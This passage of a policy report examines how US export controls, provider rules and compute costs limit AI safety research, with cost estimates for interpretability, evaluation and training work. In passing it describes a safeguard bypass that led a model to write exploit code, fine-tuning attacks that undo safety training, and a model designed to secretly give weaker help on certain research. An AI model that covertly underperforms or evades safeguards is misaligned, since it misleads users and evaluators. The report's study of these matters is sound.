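Suppose a nonprofit in Nairobi, a university laboratory in Kuala Lumpur and a university in Beijing each want to rent 64 H100s from a data centre in Frankfurt. Each request comes to about 1.01 million TPP, or 8.4% of the limit.

The Kenyan nonprofit evaluates how well models refuse dangerous requests in Swahili. It has no parent organisation, and Kenya is outside Group D:5, so its use does not count toward the limit, however many chips it rents. The provider may still ask for a registration document and the names of its directors. If a Chinese foundation pays for part of the work, the provider may also ask whether the foundation controls the nonprofit. A grant that gives the foundation no control should not make the nonprofit's use count toward the limit.

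The Malaysian laboratory would need a licence to buy these chips but does not need one to rent them. But it is working with a group at a Chinese university, and the rule covers "direct or indirect access" by restricted entities. If the Chinese researchers log in through the Malaysian account and run their own experiments, the provider should probably count the chips they use. If the Malaysian researchers run everything and only share the results, the case is less clear, because the rule also covers computing power supplied "for" a restricted entity, and a joint experiment is partly for the Chinese university. Even if all 64 chips counted, the data centre would need a licence only if its other restricted customers together used at least 694. The laboratory could help the provider decide by stating in advance who will log in and who will direct the work.

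On the more cautious reading, the control covers the Chinese university. Its 64 chips alone would not require a licence, but if other Chinese customers already use 700, the new total of 764 exceeds the limit. The provider must then apply for a licence, move the university to an unlinked site or turn it away. The university cannot predict which of these will happen because it does not know how many chips the other customers rent. If the provider knows that the university's model will serve military intelligence, the older controls may require a licence even for a single chip.

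### What providers may do beyond the law

The best defence of the control is that safety researchers rarely rent anything close to 757 H100s. A standard server with eight H100s uses about 1% of the limit. BIS says it aims to restrict computing power on a scale suited to training or running advanced models, and its threshold leaves a good deal of room for smaller work, even at Chinese universities. Outside Group D:5 and Macau, the rule does not limit how much computing power an independent university or nonprofit may rent. The Kenyan and Malaysian groups can therefore legally rent the chips they lack.

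A provider may be stricter than the law because wrongly accepting a small customer could cost it far more than refusing one. In its 2025 policy statement, BIS warned that it could place foreign companies on the Entity List for training models that support hostile military uses, even if they had broken no rule. Operators also have reason to worry about their past business. In May 2026 BIS told bona fide data centre operators that they could continue to use their existing chips "until further notice", according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026), but it also referred companies to the procedure for reporting their own violations. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the November 2026 rule's claims about the legality of earlier data centre arrangements are open to challenge. A compliance officer who is unsure how BIS will treat last year's customers may not want to take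 on a complicated new one.

One provider already restricts access much more widely than the law requires, according to a press report. EconoTimes' *Bitdeer AI Cloud Restricts Access Under U.S. Export Rules* (2026) reported in December that the cloud company Bitdeer had blocked connections from Group D:5 countries to its chip rental service and tightened its KYC reviews for all customers. EconoTimes is a minor outlet, and its short report gives little detail on the company's reasons. A block on internet addresses ignores the 12 million TPP limit, so it stops even a student in Harare who wants one chip for an evening. It also depends on the user's location, not on where their organisation has its headquarters. A Kenyan researcher at a conference in Beirut would lose access, while the Singapore office of a Chinese company could still connect and would have to be caught by the KYC review.

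Tighter reviews can also hinder customers whom the law does not restrict. A small nonprofit may have no audited accounts, or its staff may pay with a personal card that does not match the organisation's name. A doctoral student may not be authorised to sign a statement about the university's ownership, so the student's group may wait weeks for the university's administration to respond. These are predictions based on how the checks work, and nobody has measured the delays for safety researchers under the November 2026 rule.

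Evidence that cloud companies refuse researchers is also missing. EconoTimes does not mention researchers among the customers Bitdeer turned away, and the law firms' accounts give no example of a university or nonprofit that lost access to a cloud. Those firms write for companies, so they would be unlikely to hear of a laboratory that was rejected and rented from another provider. Cloud companies could settle the question by publishing how many academic applications they reject and how long they take to approve the rest.

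Bitdeer's block also covers its "Token" service. AI companies usually charge for model use by the token, a short piece of text, so such a service normally sells access to models already running on the provider's chips. If Bitdeer's does, an evaluator in Harare who wanted to test a model without renting chips could not use the service either.

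## How governments and companies limit access to the models

A British university needs no US licence to buy or rent H100s, but on the evening of 12 June 2026 it lost access to Claude Fable 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) described Fable 5 as briefly the most powerful AI model widely available to consumers. More chips would not have helped the university, because Fable 5 is a closed model. Its American developer, Anthropic, keeps the weights private and lets customers use the model over the internet. Anyone who wants to study such a model needs the developer's permission and, as the loss of access showed, may also need the US government's.

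### Eighteen days in June 2026

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days earlier. The two share one underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required the company to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any foreign person anywhere, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Unlike the chip rules, which distinguish between British and Chinese buyers, the requirement applied equally to both. It also covered anyone inside the United States who was neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, including Anthropic's own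 employees. A German doctoral student in California could still use the university's H100s but not Fable 5.

Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The know-your-customer (KYC) checks that cloud companies run would not have solved the problem, because they establish who owns an organisation, not the nationality of each user. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that the company's other models stayed available, so evaluators everywhere could still test its older systems.

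Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models (Reuters, in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). The immediate cause was that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, after which the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code to exploit one of them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, as saying that this enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

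Anthropic replied that much weaker models could do the same. It tested eight, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them reproduced the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government published little to counter it. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the letter beforehand because the law did not require it.

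In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick exempted more than 100 American institutions from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with the foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic. He did not mention Fable 5. The change allowed a German engineer at one of the exempted companies to use Mythos 5, but not a German government tester in Berlin.

The Commerce Department withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls. Mythos 5 returned more slowly because Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access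 for its foreign partners.

### What foreign researchers lost

Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the directive ended the offer within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 only in September, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The directive lasted 18 days, but ENISA waited about three months. It is unclear how much of that wait the directive caused, because the talks had already been slow.

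Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was better placed because it had tested the models before their release. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with early access to both (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). It is uncertain whether AISI kept that access after 12 June. Ticong reported that AISI could still test Mythos 5 while the model was limited to selected American organisations (*Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, 2026). She gave no dates, so this may describe only the days after 26 June.

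IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes the member of parliament Al Carns, who said that British researchers were studying the model when it became unavailable but did not identify them. TNW's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reported that Downing Street asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance". The British government denied asking for one.

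Elsewhere, officials worried mainly about the precedent. In *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2026), Kim Myuhng-joo, the head of South Korea's AI Safety Institute, described unease among the national institutes. Delegates at a meeting in Seoul had asked for earlier access to relevant US government information before any similar action. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2026), told parliament on 7 July that access to frontier models helps with uses such as advanced research.

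None of these accounts identifies an evaluation that a foreign institute or independent tester had to abandon. Anthropic's statements also don't give the number of foreign safety staff who lost access or describe what work stopped. Rozenshtein pointed out that a ban on foreign employees could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw. The damage to safety research is therefore plausible but unmeasured. Most projects can continue after an 18-day pause, but nobody planning a test in mid-June knew it would be that short.

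### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Lutnick imposed the ban with an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can use to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says that earlier letters of this kind typically concerned sales to specific customers, and calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The letter also relied partly on a regulation about military intelligence users in a short list of countries, although the ban covered foreigners from every country.

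The main legal dispute is over what, if anything, Anthropic exports when a researcher in London sends Fable 5 a question. The weights stay on the company's servers and only an answer comes back. US law treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that nothing has been released to a user who never sees the weights or the code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology does not count as a release. The regulations even exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, although engineers can reconstruct the source code from it with effort.

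The law firm Mayer Brown notes that older opinions from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept cloud services outside the export rules. It also takes the Remote Access Security Act as a sign that legislators thought BIS lacked the power that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used.

The government would probably respond by citing distillation, in which someone sends a model a very large number of questions and trains another model on the replies. Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of copying its models' abilities this way. If enough replies can reproduce a model, access to the replies begins to resemble access to the technology. This argument applies better to a company that sends millions of questions than to an evaluator who sends a few thousand.

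Rozenshtein considers another theory, under which certain answers, such as working attack code, might themselves count as controlled technology. That would support a control on those answers. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block those answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

The law is clearer for model weights, because anyone who has a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 introduced the first US control on them. It covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security never enforced this control and removed it in the November 2026 rule. The control would have affected few outside researchers anyway, because developers seldom share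 the weights of a closed model and the control did not cover remote use.

The lawsuit that challenged the letter ended without a ruling. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The November repeal of the weights control left in place the 2018 statute that Lutnick had invoked. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they avoid the voluntary review of new models that President Trump set up on 2 June. A foreign laboratory planning a year of work on a closed American model has to allow for another such letter.

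### The companies' own limits

Developers also decide whom to serve. Anthropic and OpenAI publish lists of the countries where they offer their models, and in 2025 neither list included China. In September 2025 Anthropic also barred organisations more than 50% owned by companies from places it does not serve, wherever those organisations operate. For small users, this rule is much stricter than the chip rules. A Chinese-owned laboratory in Singapore could rent 64 H100s from a data centre that stayed below the 12 million TPP limit, but Anthropic's terms would bar it from using Claude. Neither company has reported how many safety researchers its restrictions exclude.

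Customers in approved countries may still have to wait for the strongest models. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 to give people time to study its effects, and *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence research institute RUSI, describes the restricted releases of 2026 as a consolidation of that practice. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June at the US government's request. Staged release lets defenders repair their software before attackers get the same tool, but RUSI criticises the lack of published criteria for choosing who gets access first. Even governments with experienced testers are not guaranteed early access. Anthropic reportedly left AISI out of the tests before it released Mythos 5.1 in September.

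An outside evaluator who can use only the public version has to study the model and its safeguards together. A Kenyan nonprofit using Fable 5, for example, can measure how often an ordinary user gets dangerous help, but it would need Mythos 5 or a special arrangement with Anthropic to measure what the underlying model would do without its safeguards.

The safeguards can also change without a change in the model's name. While the two models were offline in June, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. More than 99% of the time, it blocks the bypass that Amazon found, but it also stops more harmless coding requests than before. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 users receive a notice and the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. An evaluator who ran the same hacking test on 11 June and 2 July might therefore get different scores from the same model, and would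 have to discard or mark the answers that came from Opus. The Batch's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* calls a score taken with the classifiers on "a moving target".

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, its documentation said that the model would detect requests about developing frontier language models and give less effective help without telling the user. After researchers protested, the company promised to make the limit visible. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, regretted that it had not dropped the limit altogether. A hidden limit is particularly harmful to evaluators, who could mistake deliberately poor help for a lack of ability. Safety researchers who train models for their experiments may still trigger the visible limit.

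### What open-weight models offer instead

Around the time Fable 5 went offline, two Chinese developers published models that anyone could download. Moonshot released Kimi K2.7-Code under a permissive licence, and Z.ai followed within days with GLM-5.2, according to Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*. Neither Lutnick nor the developers could switch off a copy already on a researcher's machine. This makes dangerous open models hard to contain, but it also lets another laboratory repeat an experiment on exactly the same model years later.

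Most interpretability research requires access to a model's weights. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says that the institute's Model Transparency team uses open weights for part of its work. Open weights also let researchers test how well a model's safety training withstands tampering. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites an experiment by Qi and colleagues in which as few as ten training examples undid the safety training of Llama 2, an open model, and of OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo. The attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than 20 cents but was possible only because OpenAI sold fine-tuning as a service, while the attack on Llama 2 required no such service.

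Open models are also cheaper to evaluate. AISI estimated that one long run of its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The same budget would therefore cover about 70 times as many runs on DeepSeek's model as on Opus.

How much researchers can learn about the frontier from these models depends on how far the models lag behind it. In mid-2026 AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the hacking skills of the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI tested only hacking, so the lag could be quite different for other abilities or for behaviors that safety researchers look for, such as deception.

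AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K3 and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after the model's release. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the two best closed models finished it in six and seven. Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish it only three months earlier.

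ExploitBench tests models on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser and gives credit for partial progress. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The best closed models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. K3's safeguards did not block any of its attempts.

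UK AISI and CAISI called these results preliminary. They could run only some of their usual tests because of the way K3 was hosted, and the simulated network had no defenders. They also switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, so K3 was compared with versions the public cannot use. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later released K3's weights under a custom licence. Developers of both open and closed models have since released stronger models, so the July figures do not measure the gap in December 2026.

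K3 failed to achieve arbitrary code execution, so researchers cannot use it to study whether a model with that skill would use it without permission. Tests on K3 also cannot show how often Fable 5's classifiers fail, or whether a new version of Claude behaves differently when it detects signs of a test. Methods developed on open models may also work on closed ones, but someone with access to the closed model has to check. Researchers in a country with only open weights can contribute a good deal to interpretability but may still be unable to verify a company's claims about the product that people in their country use.

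Researchers still need chips to run open-weight models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. At 16 bits each, they would take up 5,600 gigabytes, more than the 5,120 gigabytes of memory on 64 H100s. Rounded to 4 bits each, they would fit on 18 H100s, with little memory left for calculations. A Singaporean university would need a licence to buy those 18 chips, but not to rent them. It could instead run a much smaller open model on a single chip, but it would then learn less about the most capable systems.

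## How much computing power safety research uses

A university interpretability paper may need only four chips for a few days. One of the largest public studies of safeguards used 128 H100s for about five days per model. Both numbers are well below the 757 H100s that a foreign data centre may provide to Chinese customers without a US licence. A university in Singapore, however, needs a licence for even one advanced chip. Evaluators of closed models often need no chips of their own, but they can spend tens of thousands of dollars to use the developer's.

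### From chips to operations

Some papers report their compute in GPU-hours, others in total operations or dollars. One formula connects them:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip actually reaches. It is always below 100%, because chips spend some of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, measured 56% on H100s, and 40% is a cautious assumption for other work. An H100's peak for dense 16-bit arithmetic is 989 trillion operations per second, so 757 of them at 40% utilisation deliver in one day:

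757 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP

A single H100 performs about 3.4 × 10^19 operations per day. The legal limits apply only to computing speed, so a group with 64 H100s could stay well under them and do in 12 days the work that 757 H100s do in one day.

### Interpretability

Much of the compute in recent interpretability research goes into sparse autoencoders, small networks that turn a model's internal numbers into readable features. For each piece of text, one layer of the model computes thousands of numbers. The autoencoder converts them into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the original numbers from that list. If the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, the few nonzero features are a fair summary of what the layer computed.

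Training a single autoencoder takes little computing power. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports training one on a language model in about 24 hours with one A100, the chip that preceded the H100. Figures in *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) imply that one of its wider autoencoders took about a day to train on eight of Google's TPU v3 chips, which together are about as fast as one H100.

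Covering a whole model takes a lot of computing power because it requires many autoencoders. For Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind trained more than 400 on its Gemma 2 models, at three places in every layer of the two smaller models and in selected layers of the largest. It released more than 2,000 in total, counting versions with different numbers of active features.

Lieberum and colleagues estimate that Gemma Scope used over 20% of the compute that trained GPT-3. OpenAI used about 3.14 × 10^23 operations for GPT-3, so Gemma Scope took at least 6.3 × 10^22. Google DeepMind (2024) put Gemma Scope at about 15% of the training compute of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Google trained that model on 8 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, 15% of its training compute is about 6.5 × 10^22 operations, which is consistent with the first figure. At 40% utilisation,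 757 H100s would finish the work in about two and a half days and 64 H100s in about a month.

A university might run short of storage before it runs short of chips. Google DeepMind's team saved about 20 pebibytes of the models' internal numbers, which it compares to a million copies of English Wikipedia. The disks had to supply each autoencoder in training with more than a gibibyte per second to keep the chips busy. A group with fewer disks could recompute the numbers as needed, but that takes more chip time.

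*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the larger successor to Gemma Scope, covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The team also trained tools that span several layers, because a model can spread one concept across them. In the simplest form of these tools, doubling the number of layers quadruples the number of operations. The team used code that skips zeros to keep the growth roughly proportional to the number of layers, and shortened training by starting from the finished single-layer tools. Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2* quotes the company as saying it stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as for the first release. If compute grew in the same proportion, which is only a guess, the project would have occupied 757 H100s for about 12 days.

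Academic groups can avoid most of this computation by using the finished tools. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) used Gemma Scope's autoencoders, and its experiments took 250 GPU-hours on four A40s, an older and slower Nvidia chip. That is at most about 5 × 10^19 operations at 40% utilisation, or a thousandth of what Gemma Scope took. Groups can also train their own autoencoders on small models. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) trained 90 autoencoders on three models in about 114 hours with two A800s. Nvidia made the A800 for the Chinese market after the 2022 controls, and BIS extended the controls to it a year later.

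The Gemma Scope tools cover models with up to 27 billion parameters. A group that wants the same coverage of a much larger open-weight model has to train its own tools, and Lieberum and colleagues wrote that the cost of this training limits research outside industry.

### Evaluation

An evaluator who tests a closed model pays by the token, at prices that vary widely between models. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared nine models. At the time, Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million tokens it read and $75 per million it wrote, while Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10 and $0.40. The study tested the models as agents, which work through a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser. It made 21,730 attempts across nine benchmarks, or sets of tasks, for about $40,000, which is less than $2 per attempt.

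Few evaluators need to test so many models at once. According to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), running one agent on eight of these benchmarks costs a median of about $800, although one run of a single benchmark, GAIA, cost up to $2,829. Some tests are far cheaper, such as *CFAgentBench* (2026), which covers construction finance. Running 40 of its tasks five times each cost less than $3 on open-weight models and would have cost about $57 at the price of Claude Opus 4.8.

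Testing the strongest models on long tasks is at the other extreme. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 77 technical tasks, with up to three hours for each. One pass through the tasks cost an estimated $285 with Tencent's Hunyuan hy4, about $5,200 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $30,581 with its GPT-6 Astra. An agent sends its growing history back to the model at every step, so the third hour accounted for 51% of all spending and the first for 18%. For each model, between 83% and 99% of the money went on tasks it never solved. The estimates use list prices and leave out the discounts that some companies give for repeated text, so real bills could be lower. The benchmark measures general ability, but costs grow in the same way when evaluators test for dangerous skills, such as hacking through a whole network.

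These prices are for one attempt at each task, and results from a single attempt can be misleading. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites a customer service test on which agents succeeded 60% of the time in a single run but only 25% of the time when they had to succeed in all eight runs. Repeating the comparison by Kapoor and colleagues eight times would cost about $320,000. Researchers can shrink a question-and-answer benchmark by a factor of 100 or more without much change in how models rank. For agent benchmarks, the best method Hugging Face found is to keep only tasks of medium difficulty, which cuts the cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5.

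The chips needed for the $40,000 comparison would not come near a legal limit. Running a model takes roughly two operations per active parameter for each token. If the models averaged 100 billion active parameters, the comparison's 2.5 billion tokens would have taken 5 × 10^20 operations. That average is an assumption, because several developers keep the number secret. At 40% utilisation, 757 H100s could do the work in half an hour. Chips that answer requests often run much less efficiently, but even at a tenth of that rate the work would take about five hours.

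Staff often cost more than computing power. The research group METR rates a model by the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that staff first adapt the software to the new model, then launch six runs per task, or about 1,000 runs in all. The runs should take a day, but restarts and human checks for cheating stretch the process to at least one or two weeks.

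METR also pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the tasks, to measure how long the tasks take people. The original paper by Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025) used more than 800 human attempts totalling 2,529 hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, these would have cost about $250,000, six times what Kapoor and colleagues spent running models.

Some researchers find cheaper ways to use advanced models. *FutureSim* (2026), which tests agents on a replay of world events, used monthly coding subscriptions of about $220 each for GPT 5.5 and Opus 4.6, and estimated that paying by the token might have cost ten times as much. Evaluators in countries that OpenAI and Anthropic do not serve cannot use these subscriptions.

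### Training models for safety research

Safety researchers train their own models to learn how a dangerous ability or habit arises, or whether a safeguard survives tampering. O'Brien and colleagues, from EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute, studied data filtering, in which developers remove dangerous material from the training data. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on all the data and some without texts related to biological threats. They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training.

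Training each model took 3.14 × 10^22 operations, a tenth of GPT-3's training compute. This took about five days on 128 H100s, or 15,632 GPU-hours. The filtering added less than 1% to the compute. A compute contract worth $476,000 covered all the project's training runs.

Other filtering studies have used fewer chips at a time. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) trained models of up to 7 billion parameters. Each run fitted on a single server with eight H200s and took at most two to three days, though together the runs used more than 20,000 GPU-hours. Specialised models can be smaller. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) studied protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at modelling viral proteins but not other proteins, and the effect was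 stronger in larger models.

Researchers who want to study a model that misbehaves can usually fine-tune an existing open-weight model, which takes little compute. For example, the longest attack by O'Brien and colleagues used 300 million tokens to train a 6.9-billion-parameter model. This requires about 1.2 × 10^19 operations, or nine H100-hours at 40% utilisation.

For large models, a chip's memory matters more than its speed. Standard methods for training all of a model's weights need about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the chips must store the weights, the corrections to them, and a record of earlier corrections. A 70-billion-parameter model needs 1,120 gigabytes, or at least 14 H100s. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would need 44,800 gigabytes, or 560 H100s, not counting memory for the calculations themselves.

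A researcher can reduce this greatly by freezing the model and training a small set of added weights, but that would test a weaker form of tampering. Newer chips also help. The H200 is as fast as the H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, so 318 H200s could hold as much as 560 H100s. Because total processing performance (TPP) doesn't count memory, the switch would cut the project's TPP by more than 40%.

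### How the work compares with the legal limits

Costs in the table below are calculated at $2.50 per H100-hour, the price Hugging Face used in April 2026. O'Brien and colleagues published the operations and GPU-hours for their work. The other totals are estimates, all calculated with the formula at 40% utilisation except Gemma Scope's. RE-Bench is a METR test that gives agents eight hours and up to six H100s for each of seven research engineering tasks. The last row is a hypothetical model trained with 10^26 operations, the level at which the Diffusion Rule would have controlled a closed model's weights.

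| Work | Chips in use at once | Total FLOP | Time on 757 H100s | Cost (about) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic study of planning | 4 A40s | 5 × 10^19 | 3 minutes | $100 |
| 90 sparse autoencoders | 2 A800s | 1 × 10^20 | 6 minutes | $180 |
| One pass of RE-Bench | up to 6 H100s | up to 5 × 10^20 | up to 27 minutes | up to $840 |
| Filtering study on single servers, all runs | 8 H200s per run | 2.8 × 10^22 | 1.1 days | $50,000 |
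| One *Deep Ignorance* model | 128 H100s | 3.1 × 10^22 | 1.2 days | $39,000 |
| Gemma Scope | 4 to 16 TPUs per job | 6.3 × 10^22 | 2.4 days | $110,000 |
| One model at 10^26 operations | 29,000 H100s for 100 days | 10^26 | 10.6 years | $176 million |

*Deep Ignorance* used 128 H100s, which have a combined TPP of about 2 million. This is 17% of the 12 million TPP limit on remote access and 7.5% of the Diffusion Rule's annual allowance for small orders. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) describes that allowance as covering amounts of compute that pose no significant national security risk. By the US government's January 2025 standard, nearly all the safety research in the table therefore used too little compute to pose such a risk.

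The November 2026 rule does not apply that standard to chip sales, so a university in Singapore or Brazil that wants to buy chips gets no advantage from needing only a modest amount of computing power for safety research. For a project of a few weeks, though, renting would usually be cheaper.

Training a model near the frontier would exceed almost any of the limits. To show that data filtering works at 10^26 operations, researchers would have to train at least two models, one with the filter and one without. Finishing both in 100 days would take more than 58,000 H100s, which is more than the Diffusion Rule's basic quota for an entire middle-tier country, and would cost about $350 million. The test would be scientifically useful because filtering had a greater effect in larger protein models, and results from small language models may not carry over to the largest. But hardly any university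 could afford it, even with a licence.

A Chinese university that rented 757 H100s, the most allowed, for 90 days could perform 2.3 × 10^24 operations, enough to train about 74 models like those in *Deep Ignorance*, at a cost of about $4 million. Hosting Kimi K3 at full 16-bit precision takes at least 70 H100s, less than a tenth of the limit. Retraining all of K3's weights takes at least 560 H100s, or 74% of the limit, and the extra memory needed for calculations could push the project over it.

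### What a grant can pay for

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) capped small projects at $600,000 over three years in its 2023 call for core computer science research. The average of $200,000 a year also has to cover a student or two and the university's overheads. A few hundred dollars for an interpretability paper is trivial against this budget, and the $39,000 for one *Deep Ignorance* model is affordable, but the whole $476,000 compute contract would take almost 80% of the grant.

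The most expensive models are harder to evaluate within a year's budget. One pass of the 77-task benchmark with GPT-6 Astra would use 15% of it, and six passes, the number METR uses, would use more than 90%. *EarlyEval* (2026) describes the same problem with a software benchmark that costs more than $2,200 per pass with the most expensive model listed. It says developers repeat such tests dozens of times, so many can't afford to evaluate often. It proposes predicting early in a run whether the agent will succeed, then stopping the run.

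Hugging Face argues that academics and safety institutes now run out of money before they reach any technical limit. It bases this on prices rather than a survey of those groups. By its own figures, many one-off tests of cheap models cost less than $100, which is evidence against the claim for that kind of test.

### What researchers say they lack

The most direct evidence on academic hardware comes from *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), which surveyed 50 AI academics at 35 institutions in April 2024. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Four GPUs are enough for the less compute-intensive interpretability studies above, but far less than 128 H100s. The lack of cloud budgets also weakens the argument that researchers who cannot buy chips can rent them. The survey is small and more than two years old, and its respondents came through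 word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels, so it may not be representative.

The NSF workshop report *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) says a shared campus system typically has a few hundred data centre GPUs, and researchers often wait a long time to use them. Many American universities, which need no export licence, therefore had fewer chips than a foreign data centre may now rent to Chinese customers without a licence. The report also says academics' research suffers because they cannot obtain the large commercial models themselves.

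Public supercomputers ease the shortage mainly for universities that are already strong. According to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), researchers at the most research-intensive US universities made up about 71% of users of national computing resources from 2014 to 2023 and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time.

More chips might not produce better research. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) argues this from papers at leading conferences on language processing, though it also cites an earlier study that found a link between GPU resources and citations. Neither result settles whether more chips improve safety research, where a test of the strongest model may be valuable even if few people cite it.

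A shortage of staff can limit even a well-connected group. METR said in 2026 that it had limited capacity and could not promise to cover every notable model, but it did not mention a shortage of chips. Its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a published result.

None of these surveys singles out safety researchers, and few of the answers are likely to come from poorer countries. Two of the three cover only the United States. *Bangladesh AI Readiness* (2026), which draws on the views of students, companies and officials, is a rare source on another country. Students said that without GPUs their AI courses covered only mathematics, and they could not experiment on a model. A junior developer missed a deadline for lack of practical experience with GPUs. Another participant said there was no money to buy enough of them. Bangladeshi buyers needed no US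 licence in practice when the researchers gathered these accounts, so the shortage must have had other causes, and participants pointed to money.

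## Where the chips are and how much of the gap the rules explain

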